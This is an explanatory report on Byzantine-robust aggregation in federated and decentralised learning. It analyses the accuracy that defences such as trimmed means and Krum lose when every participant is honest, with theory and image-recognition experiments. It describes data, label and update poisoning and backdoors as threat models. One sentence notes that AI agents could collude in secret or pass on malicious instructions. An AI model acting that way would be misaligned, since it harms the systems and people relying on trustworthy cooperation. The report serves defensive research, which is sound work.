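# Robust decentralised systems that keep performance when no adversary is present: design trade-offs and current research directions

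## What is a robust decentralised system, and how is its performance without an adversary measured?

A decentralised system is a group of machines, robots or software agents that produce a common result while each keeps its own data and does its own computing. Researchers call the members nodes, workers, clients or agents; this report calls them all participants. The system is robust, or resilient, if the result stays usable when some participants break down, send false information or fall under an attacker's control. Designers usually achieve this by limiting trust in individual participants. They discount unusual messages, have several participants repeat the same work, or make everyone wait for confirmation. These measures reduce performance even when every participant is honest.

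Machine learning is a much-studied case. *A survey on secure decentralized optimization and learning* (Liu, Bastianello and colleagues, 2024) describes two architectures. In the federated architecture, each participant holds a private dataset and a copy of the model. It computes a gradient, which is the direction in which to change the model's parameters to reduce errors on its own data. It changes the model slightly in that direction and sends the gradient or the changed model to a server. The server averages what it receives and sends the average back to every participant, and the cycle repeats. Google trains predictive keyboards for smartphones this way. The peer-to-peer architecture has no server. Each participant averages its model with those of its neighbours in a communication network, and over many rounds the copies converge.

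Decentralised control works much like the peer-to-peer case, except that the shared quantity is a speed, a position or a time of day, and each participant acts on it immediately. A vehicle in a convoy reads its own instruments, receives its neighbours' readings and adjusts its own value towards theirs. Engineers call the resulting agreement consensus.

All these systems average, which makes them vulnerable. As *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) points out for model training, one message containing a large enough number can move a plain average to any value. Liu and colleagues observe that agreeing on the mean of everyone's starting values makes no sense if some of those values are lies. The usual goal is therefore for honest participants to agree on some value within the range of their own starting values. This goal is weaker than reaching the average, so a system that meets it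 may settle away from the true average even when nobody lies.

### The Byzantine fault model

The standard model of a lying participant came from work on aircraft control. In the 1970s engineers at SRI International, a research institute in California, were designing SIFT, a flight computer meant to survive the failure of some of its parts. *The Consensus Problem in Fault-Tolerant Computing* (Barborak, Malek and Dahbura, 1993) recounts that the designers needed provable reliability and so assumed nothing about how a faulty clock behaves. They found that masking one faulty clock takes at least three good ones. *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (Pease, Shostak and Lamport, 1980) extended the result to any number of faults, showing that tolerating f faulty processors takes 3f + 1 processors in all. Until then, by Lamport's account, engineers had generally assumed that three processors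 could tolerate one fault.

The term "Byzantine" comes from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* describes a commander who sends an order to his lieutenants by messenger. Any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent.

Three generals cannot guarantee agreement if one is a traitor. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 says he was told to retreat. If Lieutenant 2 is the traitor, Lieutenant 1 has to attack. But Lieutenant 1 would receive the same two messages if the commander were the traitor and had sent different orders, so he has to attack in that case too. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 has to retreat, so the two loyal lieutenants act differently. With a fourth general, each lieutenant has three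 reports of the order, one direct and two relayed, and follows the majority. If the commander is loyal, at least two of the three reports each loyal lieutenant receives match his order. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants relay his orders honestly, so they have the same three reports and make the same decision.

A Byzantine participant may send anything, including different messages to different receivers, and may collude with others. The model covers accidental faults as well as planned deception. For example, a marginal voltage on a wire is a Byzantine fault if some circuits read it as 0 and others as 1.

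### From crashes to patient attackers

Barborak and colleagues order faults into nested classes, so a defence against a wider class also covers the narrower ones inside it. In the narrowest class, a participant stops and announces that it has stopped. Each wider class adds another fault: crashing without announcing it, then omitting messages, then answering at the wrong time, then computing a wrong result but sending the same one to everybody. Byzantine faults include all of these.

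Random faults should be treated separately from malicious ones because they can take far fewer resources to handle. A signature on each message stops a faulty participant from misreporting what others sent. Signatures that resist a malicious participant require cryptography, but for random malfunction Lamport and colleagues need only multiplication by a secret number, because a broken processor is very unlikely to produce a valid signature by chance. In his later note on the 1980 paper, Lamport complains that most people missed this distinction. They ruled out signatures as too demanding and installed 3f + 1 processors where 2f + 1 would have been enough, an early example of systems running with constant overhead to guard against an adversary that was not present.

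An intermediate kind of attacker in model training corrupts the data but follows the training procedure. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026) separates data poisoning, in which the attacker alters training examples or labels, from update poisoning, in which the attacker submits gradients that need not correspond to any real dataset. A backdoor is a subtler form of poisoning in which the model behaves normally until an input contains the attacker's trigger. A data poisoner can send only messages that the procedure could produce from its altered data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* finds that a Byzantine participant, which can send anything, does more harm to a model's performance on new data.

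Attackers are harder to defend against when they collude or know how the defence works. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) tests a defence against attackers of varying strength. In the weakest case, the corrupted machines are chosen at random, collude only to a limited extent, and stay the same for several rounds at a time. In the strongest, the attackers know everything, including the defence protocol, and can change from one round to the next. An attacker who knows the defence can send messages that fall just within its limits. An attacker can also behave correctly for a long time before attacking, which undermines any defence that trusts participants because of their past behaviour.

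Differences among honest participants complicate all of this. For example, a hospital with unusual patients sends unusual gradients. This variation among honest messages is called heterogeneity, and according to the 2026 survey, when it is severe, an honest minority can look just like an attack.

### Benign cost and what it is paid in

Let n be the number of participants, f the number that are actually Byzantine, and f̂ the number that the defence is set to tolerate. Conditions are benign when f is zero, meaning that every participant is honest and working, though their data or views may differ. The benign performance loss of a defence is how much worse the system performs in benign conditions than the same system would without the defence. Designers choose f̂ in advance and seldom learn f, so the system incurs this loss whenever they defend against an attack that does not come.

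Machine learning researchers most often measure performance by accuracy. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (2025) finds, in theory and in experiments, that raising f̂, the estimated number of Byzantine clients, can worsen the trained model when few or no clients are Byzantine. *On the Tension Between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2025) proves lower bounds on this loss for the usual robust rules, so some of it is unavoidable with those rules.

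Replicated computers lose performance mainly through lower throughput and longer delays. The classical way to mask faults is to give n processors the same job and take a majority vote, but Barborak and colleagues note that the group then does no more work than a single processor. Cross-checking adds the delay. With ten generals and up to three traitors, the basic algorithm of Lamport and colleagues takes four rounds and sends 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 = 3,024 messages in the last round alone, whether or not a traitor is present. A trusted commander would need one round and nine messages. Later agreement protocols are far more efficient, but the 1982 paper's judgement that reliability against arbitrary faults "seems to be inherently expensive" shaped the work that followed.

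The extra computation and links that robustness requires are less visible. Averaging n messages of d numbers each takes on the order of nd operations. Krum, a robust rule that picks the message closest to its neighbours, compares every pair of messages, so its work grows with n². A network that relays unsigned messages needs at least 2f̂ + 1 separate paths between any two participants to reach Byzantine agreement, and its operators have to build and maintain those paths.

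Finally, where participants make their own decisions, a defence can reduce their willingness to cooperate, which is the hardest loss to measure. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka et al., 2025) lists the trade-offs between security, performance and coordination among the field's defining problems. Free-form language lets AI agents take on tasks nobody specified beforehand, but it also lets them collude in secret or pass on malicious instructions. A defence that restricts what agents may tell one another, or makes them doubt what they hear, will also prevent some useful cooperation.

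### Why one score is not enough

A defence needs at least two scores, one with an attack and one without. A rule that discards every message and always outputs zero would get a perfect score on resistance alone, since no attacker can change its output, but it is useless. The plain average works well without an attacker but is easily manipulated by one. The score without an attack means little unless the undefended system has also been run on the same data with the same participants.

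In statistics, Hampel's *Robust Estimation* (1973) gives the main aim of the subject as limiting the influence of gross errors while staying nearly optimal when the assumed model holds exactly. Researchers in distributed learning were slower to adopt the goal of near-optimal performance when nothing is wrong. Yang and colleagues remark that Byzantine workers are not always present in applications, and that they knew of almost no earlier theory on how robust rules perform without them.

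The score under attack is also harder to trust than the benign score, because it holds only for the attacks tested. *Stress-Testing Byzantine Defenses under Data Heterogeneity* took two older attacks, designed for participants with similar data, and recalibrated them to the wider spread of honest messages that dissimilar data produce. The recalibrated attacks were significantly more effective and often outperformed attacks designed specifically for dissimilar data. A good score under attack is therefore an optimistic estimate. The benign score does not depend on the choice of attack, but it does depend on how much the participants' data differ, and a test in which all participants hold similar data will tend to make the defence look better than it is.

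### Ten thermometers

Suppose ten participants measure the temperature of a hall, and all are honest. In order, they report 18.9, 19.2, 19.4, 19.5, 19.6, 19.8, 20.1, 20.5, 21.0 and 22.0 degrees. The quantity wanted is the average over the hall, 20.0. Three aggregation rules (functions that combine the messages into one result) are in common use:

- The mean adds the readings and divides by ten.
- The median takes the middle reading or, with an even number, the midpoint of the middle two.
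- The trimmed mean drops the f̂ highest and f̂ lowest readings and averages the rest. Here f̂ is 1, so eight readings remain.

Now let the participant that measured 20.1 report 100 instead, and then let the one that measured 19.8 do the same.

| Rule | All ten honest | One reports 100 | Two report 100 | False readings needed to move the result without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.00 | 27.99 | 36.01 | 1 of 10 |
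| Median | 19.70 | 19.70 | 20.05 | 5 of 10 |
| Trimmed mean, f̂ = 1 | 19.89 | 20.13 | 30.15 | 2 of 10 |
| Average of the honest readings, for comparison | 20.00 | 19.99 | 20.01 | – |

The first column of results shows the error when every participant is honest. The median is off by 0.30 degrees and the trimmed mean by 0.11, because both give little or no weight to the warm corner, where an honest thermometer read 22.0. One false reading then moves the mean by eight degrees but doesn't change the median, because the falsified reading was already above it. Whatever number that one participant sends, the trimmed mean stays between 19.74 and 20.13. If a second participant also sends a false 100, trimming removes only one of the two, and the trimmed mean no longer stays within that range.

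The last column gives the breakdown point, the share of inputs that must be corrupted before a rule's output can move without limit. *Non-asymptotic analysis and inference for an outlyingness induced winsorized mean* traces this finite-sample definition to Donoho and Huber in 1983. With n inputs, the mean's breakdown point is 1/n, which approaches zero as n grows, and the median's is about one half. In model training, each message is a long list of numbers, and the simplest robust rules apply the median or the trimmed mean to each position in the list separately.

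A breakdown point measures how many dishonest participants a rule can tolerate, not how precise the rule is when everyone is honest. Statisticians measure that precision by efficiency, which compares the variance of a rule's result over many repetitions with that of the best available rule. If readings follow the normal distribution (the bell curve), the best rule is the mean, with variance σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single reading and n is the number of readings. For large n, the median's variance is about π/2, or 1.57, times as large. Its efficiency is therefore 2/π, roughly 64%, so a median needs about 157 honest participants to match the precision of a mean over 100. The typical error grows less than the variance, and Cook, in an article on his website, puts the median's standard error at about 25% above the mean's. The efficiency of trimming lies between that of the median and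 the mean, and light trimming loses little efficiency.

These figures assume perfectly clean data, which Hampel thought rare. He collected reports from engineering, medicine and seismology and concluded that datasets typically contain 5–10% wrong values, even without malice. He also cites a calculation by the statistician John Tukey, who mixed normal readings with up to 10% of readings three times as widely scattered. At 10%, the mean's efficiency fell to about 70%, below the median's, while a mean trimmed by 6% stayed above about 95% over the whole range. A lightly defended average can therefore outperform an undefended one in an ordinary deployment without an attacker, and tests on hand-cleaned data overstate how much performance the defence would sacrifice there. This holds if the stray values are mistakes, but if they are honest reports from participants whose circumstances differ, like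 the thermometer in the warm corner, trimming them discards information.

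## Why does a robust average lose accuracy when every participant is honest?

The trimmed mean of the ten thermometers missed the true average by 0.11 degrees because it dropped an honest reading from a warm corner. A better rule might have kept that reading, but no rule can keep every such reading and still resist dishonest participants. Some sets of honest messages are identical to those received during an attack, so a rule that withstands the attack must give the wrong result when everyone is honest. In the worst case, this error has a known minimum size, and longer training does not remove it. In one experiment with very dissimilar data, the defence reduced the model's accuracy by a third.

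### The robustness coefficient

The usual yardstick comes from *Fixing by Mixing* (2023), a paper on training with dissimilar data. Take n messages, each a number or a list of numbers, of which f come from Byzantine participants. Let m be the average of the n − f honest messages and v their variance, meaning the average squared distance between an honest message and m. An aggregation rule is (f, κ)-robust if

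(distance from the rule's output to m)² ≤ κ × v

for every possible set of messages and every choice of which n − f of them are honest. The definition has to cover every choice because the server does not know who is lying. The number κ is the robustness coefficient, and smaller is better. At κ = 1 the output can miss the honest average by one standard deviation of the honest messages, and at κ = 0.25 by half of one. The plain mean has κ = 0 when f is zero. For any larger f it has no finite κ, since a single liar can move it any distance.

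If the honest messages all agree, v is zero, and the rule must return exactly the value they share. Any reasonable rule would do this because the honest messages form a majority, as Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues point out in *Byzantine Machine Learning* (2026). If the honest messages disagree, the permitted error grows with the disagreement.

Any number above a valid κ is also valid, so the original definition does not give each rule a single score, and researchers published whatever value they could prove. Bareilles and colleagues define the coefficient as the smallest valid value and find that several published guarantees previously thought to be tight are loose. Ranking rules by their published coefficients is therefore risky.

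### The error no robust rule can avoid

In *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, Chen, Zhang and Huang prove a lower bound on κ using a very small example. Suppose a rule tolerates up to f̂ Byzantine participants, and that n − f̂ of the n participants report 0 while the other f̂ report 1.

Suppose f̂ of the n participants report 1 and the rest report 0. If everyone who reports 1 is lying, the honest messages are all 0 and their variance is zero, so the rule must output 0. If everyone is honest, the true average is f̂/n, but the server receives the same messages, so the rule still outputs 0 and is off by f̂/n.

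It remains to compare that error with the variance. The squared error is (f̂/n)². The variance of a set of zeros and ones, of which a share f̂/n are ones, is (f̂/n) × (1 − f̂/n). Dividing the first by the second gives

κ ≥ f̂ / (n − f̂)

When all 16 participants are honest and f̂ = 1, the rule misses the average by 1/16, so κ is at least 1/15 (about 0.07) and the error is about a quarter of the standard deviation. With f̂ = 7, the most that 16 participants can tolerate, the rule misses by 7/16, so κ is at least 7/9 (about 0.78) and the error is 88% of the standard deviation.

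The bound depends only on the ratio of f̂ to n, so recruiting more participants does not lower it if the designer always plans for the same percentage of liars. With 160 participants and f̂ = 70, the bound is still 7/9. If f̂ stays at 7 while the group grows to 160, the bound falls to 7/153, less than 0.05.

Yang and colleagues calculated worst-case error coefficients for particular rules when every participant is honest. The trimmed mean has a coefficient of exactly f̂/(n − f̂), the lowest possible for any rule with the same tolerance. The median has no f̂ to adjust, so its coefficient is always that of the most heavily trimmed mean, which is 7/9 for 16 participants. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the messages, has a coefficient of 1. A designer who expects few attackers can therefore limit the worst-case loss by using a lightly trimmed mean, but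 neither kind of median can be adjusted in this way.

### Why longer training does not remove the error

The error matters because it has the same direction in every round, so it does not cancel out over time as random errors do.

Suppose 16 participants train a model with a single parameter, w. For nine of them, the loss (the measure of the model's errors) on their data is w², which is smallest at w = 0. For the other seven, it is (w + 1)², which is smallest at w = −1. The average loss over all 16 is smallest at w = −7/16.

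The nine send the gradient 2w, and the seven send 2w + 2. Plain averaging gives 2w + 7/8, which is zero at the correct value, w = −7/16. Nine of the gradients are identical, so a rule with f̂ = 7 has to return 2w, which is zero at w = 0. With a suitable step size, the model settles at 0, and further training does not move it. The error is not visible at the server, because the aggregated gradient has shrunk to zero, as it should at the end of training.

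Chen and colleagues build their general proof on losses of this form. Let G² be an upper limit on the variance of the honest gradients, so that a larger G² means greater heterogeneity. In benign conditions, no robust rule can guarantee that the squared gradient of the true average loss falls below

f̂G² / (n − f̂)

In the example, the gradients have a variance of 63/64. Multiplying this by 7/9 gives 49/64, which is the square of 7/8, the gradient that remains at w = 0.

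A similar floor applies to the loss itself if it satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the excess loss at any point to be at most 1/(2μ) times the squared gradient norm there, for some positive constant μ. This condition rules out poor local minima, but the excess loss still has a floor of f̂G²/(2μ(n − f̂)) that more training rounds cannot lower.

Yang and colleagues proved lower bounds of this kind for ordinary gradient descent, for general non-convex losses and under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. They also proved that these bounds are tight, so a better analysis cannot raise them.

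Changing the training method does not help either, if the method receives only the aggregated message. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) constructs two problems with different best models and a robust rule that returns the same result for both. Any such method therefore takes the same steps in both problems and must end with an error in at least one.

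These results assume a fixed limit G² on how far honest gradients differ, and many ordinary problems have no such limit. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) gives least-squares regression, the standard way to fit a line to data, as an example. If two participants have losses w² and 2w², their gradients are 2w and 4w, and the difference between them grows without limit as w moves away from zero. The lower bounds still hold without the assumption, because the wider class of problems contains the examples that prove them. The guarantees that the loss is no worse than a certain amount do not automatically carry over. Under a more realistic model of heterogeneity, the paper also finds that the breakdown point is below the classical one half, so dissimilar data reduce the number of attackers that any defence can survive.

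### Planning for too many attackers or too few

Chen and colleagues extend the bound to every combination of f and f̂ in which f̂ is at least f. Their proof needs one change to the zeros and ones: f of the participants who report 0 are now Byzantine. They do nothing unusual and simply agree with the majority. The rule still outputs 0, but the average of the honest messages is now f̂/(n − f), and the same arithmetic gives

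κ ≥ f̂ / (n − f − f̂)

With no attackers, this bound equals the earlier one. When f = f̂, it becomes f̂/(n − 2f̂), which was already known. For 16 participants and f̂ = 7, the bound rises from 0.78 with no attackers to 3.5 with seven.

Chen and colleagues also give a rule, a version of Krum that first averages each message with its nearest neighbours, whose coefficient is at most 84 times this bound. They call the bound order-optimal, meaning it correctly describes how the loss grows as f̂ rises, but it is a much looser guide to the size of the loss. With 16 participants, f̂ = 1 and no attackers, the rule's coefficient is guaranteed to be at most 5.6, while the lower bound is 0.07. Only the benign case has an exact answer, which comes from the trimmed mean.

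Overestimating f makes the bound worse but keeps the protection, because a rule that is robust to f̂ attackers is also robust to any smaller number with the same κ. Underestimating f can remove the protection, as it did in the example of the ten thermometers, where a trimmed mean set for one false reading failed to remove a second. If the honest messages all agree, their variance is zero, so no finite κ can bound the error that the remaining false reading causes.

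The damage can accumulate over a training run. Chen and colleagues construct an attack on the trimmed mean in which the attackers send larger numbers every round, and the model's parameter grows without limit from any starting point and with any constant step size. This growth may not occur with a weaker attack or a different rule. The median, for example, has no f̂ to set too low. But if a designer plans for too few attackers, the rule's guarantee no longer holds.

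### A test on image recognition

Chen and colleagues tested both kinds of mistake by training ResNet-20, a small image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of pictures in ten classes. They divided the 50,000 training pictures equally among 16 clients and varied the mix of classes, from a similar mixture for every client to divisions where each client's pictures came mostly from a few classes. The server combined the clients' updates with a trimmed mean, using every f̂ from 0 (the plain average) to 7. In half of the runs all 16 clients were honest, and in the other half four of them sent random numbers.

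The table gives the percentage of pictures the trained model classified correctly. Guessing would score about 10%. The second column is the bound f̂/(16 − f̂) for the case without attackers.

| f̂ | Smallest possible κ, no attackers | No attackers, very unequal data | No attackers, moderately unequal | No attackers, nearly equal | Four attackers, very unequal data | Four attackers, nearly equal |
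|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 65.61 | 78.76 | 80.24 | 10.01 | 10.01 |
| 1 | 0.07 | 62.28 | 77.31 | 79.45 | 12.85 | 10.00 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 53.01 | 77.13 | 79.63 | 9.17 | 9.85 |
| 3 | 0.23 | 51.87 | 76.76 | 78.28 | 11.46 | 25.70 |
| 4 | 0.33 | 48.47 | 76.80 | 77.93 | 54.58 | 75.80 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 47.25 | 76.93 | 77.67 | 49.83 | 75.77 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 45.27 | 75.32 | 77.91 | 47.65 | 74.35 |
| 7 | 0.78 | 43.38 | 75.01 | 77.87 | 43.69 | 74.02 |

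When every client is honest, raising f̂ from 0 to 7 lowers accuracy sharply only if the data is very unequal. The loss is 22 percentage points in that case, under four on moderately unequal data, and just over two on nearly equal data.

These results agree with the theory that a larger f̂ does more harm, but they follow a different pattern. The bound rises faster and faster as f̂ grows, whereas accuracy on the very unequal data falls most steeply at the start, dropping nine points from f̂ = 1 to f̂ = 2 and two points from 6 to 7. This is not a contradiction, because the bound applies to a squared gradient rather than to accuracy, but it makes the formula a poor guide to how much accuracy falls when f̂ increases by one.

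With four attackers, underestimating their number reduces accuracy far more than overestimating it. On very unequal data, the model reaches 54.58% accuracy with f̂ = 4 but only 11.46% with f̂ = 3, barely better than guessing. Overestimating by three, with f̂ = 7, loses 11 points compared with f̂ = 4. On nearly equal data, the same overestimate loses less than two points, while underestimating by one loses 50.

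In the table, with f̂ = 4 and very unequal data, the model is more accurate with four attackers (54.58%) than with none (48.47%). This is probably because the trimmed mean discards the four highest and four lowest values at every position. If nobody attacks, all eight are honest. The attackers' large random numbers tend to fall at the extremes, so four attackers take up about half of the discarded places and more honest values survive. A subtler attacker would keep its numbers among the honest ones, and accuracy in the four-attacker columns would then be lower.

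The figures also give a rough estimate of when a defence is worth having. Suppose a designer must choose between a plain average and f̂ = 4, expects either no attackers or four of this crude kind, and cares only about average accuracy. On very unequal data, the defence lowers accuracy by 17 points if nobody attacks and raises it by 45 if four clients do, so it improves expected accuracy only if the chance of an attack exceeds about 28%. On nearly equal data, the loss is 2 points and the gain is 66, so a chance of about 3% is enough. In practice, an operator would notice a model that does no better than guessing and could train it again, which raises both thresholds.

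Yang and colleagues also trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 without any attackers, and found some larger drops in accuracy. On very unequal data, the plain average reached about 89%. A trimmed mean with f̂ = 7 fell to 10%, which is no better than guessing, and Multi-Krum, which averages the messages closest to the others, fell to about 40%. The plain averages in the two studies differ by more than 20 points, so the training set-ups are not comparable and neither study gives a general figure for the accuracy lost at f̂ = 7. Both studies found that heavy trimming works badly on very dissimilar data.

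Based on that paper, its research group's *ICML 2025 Accepted Papers* (NJU MCG, 2025) recommends that operators use a robust rule for most of the training, to prevent crashes and restarts, and switch to plain averaging near the end if the machines are healthy. This fits the theory, since the floor matters only once the model is close to it. The switch depends on knowing that the machines are healthy, which is easier in a company's own data centre than among strangers' phones.

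### Ordinary cases are milder than the worst case

The lower bounds describe the worst possible set of honest messages, and most sets give a smaller squared error relative to their variance. The ten thermometer readings had a variance of 0.79, and the trimmed mean had a squared error of 0.013, which is 0.016 times the variance. The bound for ten participants and f̂ = 1 is 1/9, or 0.11, about seven times as large.

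The zeros and ones cause such a large error because they are lopsided. If honest messages are spread evenly on both sides of their average, the high and low values that a trimmed mean removes balance each other, and the error is zero however wide the spread. A modest group of participants with similar, unusual data makes the messages lopsided, so it does cause an error. G² measures only the width of the spread, which is another reason it predicts the actual loss poorly.

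Robust averages can do even better when every participant draws its data from the same source. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* finds that, in this setting, the error of a good robust method shrinks at the usual rate as the amount of data grows, provided there are few or no Byzantine machines. However, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, give realistic examples in which the leading robust rules of the time fail to converge even when there are no attackers and all participants' data have the same distribution.

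Random batches can produce such a failure, because a participant usually computes each gradient on a small random sample of its data. Suppose one batch in ten contains a rare kind of example and gives a gradient of 1, while the rest give 0. The average is 0.1, but the median is 0 in almost every round, so the model hardly ever learns from the rare examples. The messages are skewed even though every participant has the same data source. Larger batches reduce the problem because each contains roughly the same proportion of rare examples as the full data.

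A robust rule can also slow training without biasing it. Averaging n gradients cancels much of their random noise, and a rule that uses fewer gradients cancels less. *Fast and Robust Distributed Learning* (2019) considers the extreme case of Krum, which uses only one participant's gradient. When nobody is Byzantine, Krum can need up to n times as many steps as averaging. The paper aims for a rule that progresses at (n − f)/n of the speed of averaging, as if it used every gradient except those of the f suspected participants. With 16 participants and four suspects, that would be three quarters of the speed of averaging, compared with one sixteenth for Krum in the worst case.

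Since the worst case is unusual, a rule might behave like the plain average most of the time and discount messages only when some are clear outliers. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) proposes such a rule, FedTether, which measures each client's distance from a median, relative to the typical spread, and gives full weight to every client whose distance is below a threshold. The paper reports that other robust rules lost more accuracy as the datasets became harder, because they gave less weight to honest but unusual clients, while FedTether had "no robustness tax". That can hold for the datasets tested without holding in general, because given nine zeros and seven ones, any rule of this type must either discount the ones, and make the same error as the trimmed mean, or give them full weight and lose its guarantee against seven liars.

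### Who bears the loss

The defence can help some honest participants while harming others. In the example with one parameter, plain averaging leaves the model at w = −7/16, where each of the nine majority participants has a loss of 0.19 and each of the seven minority participants has a loss of 0.32. The robust rule leaves it at w = 0, which reduces each majority participant's loss to zero but raises each minority participant's to 1. The average loss over all 16 rises from 0.25 to 0.44.

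With a minority of one and f̂ = 1, the change is smaller. A single unusual participant has little influence on a plain average of 16, so that participant's loss is already 0.88 without the defence and rises to 1 with it. Robust aggregation increases loss most for groups that are large enough to influence the average noticeably but small enough for the rule to treat as possible attackers. A handful of hospitals that serve an elderly population would be in this position.

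Something similar probably happened in the image test. When a client holds most of the pictures of one class, its updates provide most of the information about that class. At the positions in the model that matter for recognising the class, this client's numbers will often be the highest or the lowest, so the trimmed mean discards them. Chen and colleagues report only the overall accuracy across all ten classes, so their results cannot confirm this. But a model that is 43% accurate overall could be nearly as good as before on common kinds of data and useless on the kinds that only a few clients hold, and those clients would have the least reason to keep taking part.

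## How does the loss depend on the attacker the designer plans for?

The error floor f̂/(n − f̂) comes from planning for participants who may send anything. Under that assumption, a server must treat seven unusual hospitals the same way as seven colluding attackers. A designer who can rule out the worst behaviour has more options, and in one case can keep the plain average and lose no performance when no attacker is present. But if the assumption about the attacker is false, the protection may disappear altogether.

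### An attacker who can only mislabel data

*Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and Ling, 2024) studies an attacker who can change only the labels on training examples. Its example is a large organisation that trains a spam filter on its users' mail. The system is too secure for a hostile user to tamper with the training software, but the user can still mark spam as legitimate. The user's computer then follows the training procedure exactly and calculates a correct gradient from wrong labels.

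A gradient computed from a falsely labelled example cannot be arbitrarily large. In softmax regression, a simple classifier that gives each class a probability, an example's gradient is its input (such as the pixel values of a picture) multiplied by the differences between the predicted probabilities and the label. A false label changes these differences but not the input, and no difference can exceed 1.

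Let A be the largest distance between a poisoned participant's gradient and the honest average, and let ξ be the largest distance between an honest participant's gradient and that average. If a share δ of the participants is poisoned, the plain mean gives them a total weight of δ, so it differs from the honest average by at most δA. A robust rule differs from it by up to ρξ, where ρ is a coefficient much like κ. For any rule, ρ is at least δ/(1 − 2δ) when δ is at most a third. With one poisoned participant in ten, these bounds are 0.1A for the mean and, at best, 0.125ξ for a robust rule, so the mean has the better guarantee whenever A is less than 1.25ξ.

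Peng and colleagues show that A and ξ are of similar size when every honest participant holds examples of a single class that nobody else has. For example, if a participant's pictures are all sevens, its gradient already differs from the others about as much as false labels could make it differ. The mean's error is then also of the smallest possible order, whatever the share of poisoned participants.

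In an extended version of the paper, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) report an experiment in which ten participants trained a small neural network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. One participant had false labels on a share of its pictures that varied from none to all. The table shows the percentage of digits classified correctly with the mean, with a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end, and with whichever of four robust rules did best in each case.

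| Division of the data | No false labels: mean | No false labels: trimmed mean | No false labels: best robust rule | One participant all false: mean | One participant all false: trimmed mean | One participant all false: best robust rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly equal | 94.41 | 94.29 | 94.29 | 94.15 | 93.71 | 94.37 |
| Unequal | 94.07 | 91.34 | 94.04 | 83.27 | 80.54 | 94.49 |
| Very unequal | 94.26 | 85.23 | 92.99 | 83.12 | 75.14 | 93.96 |
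| Extremely unequal | 94.56 | 80.08 | 91.64 | 85.05 | 72.58 | 82.78 |

With no false labels, the trimmed mean loses over 14 points on the most unequal data, even though the designer plans for only one attacker. Centred clipping, which shortens distant messages instead of discarding them, loses about three points.

The columns with false labels support a narrower claim than the paper's title. When all of one participant's labels are false, the mean beats every robust rule only on the most unequal data. In the two middle rows, it trails the best rule, LFighter, by about 11 points. LFighter groups similar gradients into clusters and discards the small, dense cluster it treats as poisoned. The mean does better against a less thorough attacker. On the very unequal data, it leads when at most 80% of that participant's labels are false.

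On the very unequal data, however, LFighter reaches 93.96% accuracy with the attacker present but only 85.17% without one, presumably because it then discards honest participants. Its accuracy is about 11 points higher than the mean's under this attack and nine points lower without it. For a designer who cares about average accuracy, LFighter is the better choice only if the chance of such an attack is above roughly 46%.

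The pattern partly extends to larger attacks and other architectures. Peng and colleagues found that the mean still generally outperformed robust rules with two or three poisoned participants out of ten, when each class's data belonged to one participant. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) extends the analysis to networks without a server, where each participant takes a weighted mean of its neighbours' models. The shape of the network affects the errors of robust rules but not the error of the weighted mean.

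All of this holds only if the attacker can do nothing but change labels. A hostile participant that can also alter the inputs can make them much larger, which makes its gradient much larger too. If it controls the software, it can send any number, and one such message can ruin a plain mean.

### Poisoned data and arbitrary messages

An attacker who can replace its whole dataset but still runs the training procedure correctly is stronger than a mislabeller and weaker than a Byzantine participant. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) concluded in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* that a defence against arbitrary messages is not excessive for such an attacker.

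If f of the n participants have poisoned data, they can provably force an excess loss of the order of (f/n) × G²/μ, where G² bounds the variance of the honest gradients and μ is the constant in the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. A trimmed mean combined with momentum, where each participant sends a running average of its recent gradients, provably achieves an error of the same order even when the f participants can send anything. Planning for the stronger attacker therefore does not increase the order of the error.

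This result is compatible with the one on mislabelling, because Farhadkhani and colleagues allow the poisoned data to be anything, so nothing keeps the attacker's gradients close to the honest ones. They also compare errors only up to a constant factor. For a small share of attackers, the mean and the trimmed mean have errors of the same order even under label poisoning, so a difference of 14 points in accuracy can fall within that constant factor. A designer choosing between two rules for ten participants needs to know the constant as well as the order.

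The same paper compares concentrated and scattered poisoning. Suppose a tenth of all training examples are corrupt. If they make up the entire datasets of a tenth of the participants, the error grows with the differences between participants. If instead a tenth of each participant's examples are corrupt, the error grows only with the spread of examples within each participant's data. So when participants differ greatly, a few wholly corrupt datasets do more damage than the same number of corrupt examples spread evenly across participants.

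These results concern performance on the training data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, by Boudou and colleagues, proves that arbitrary messages do more harm than poisoned data to performance on new data. The paper measures uniform stability, which is how much the model's loss on any example can change if one training example from an honest participant is replaced and the model is retrained. If that change is small, the model's average loss on new data must be close to its loss on the training data.

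They analysed a robust rule called SMEA, which looks for the n − f messages that agree best with one another and averages those. For convex losses (bowl-shaped, with no poor local minima), f participants with poisoned data add an amount proportional to f/(n − f) to the instability. If they can send arbitrary messages and make up at least a third of the group, the added amount is at least proportional to

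√(f / (n − 2f))

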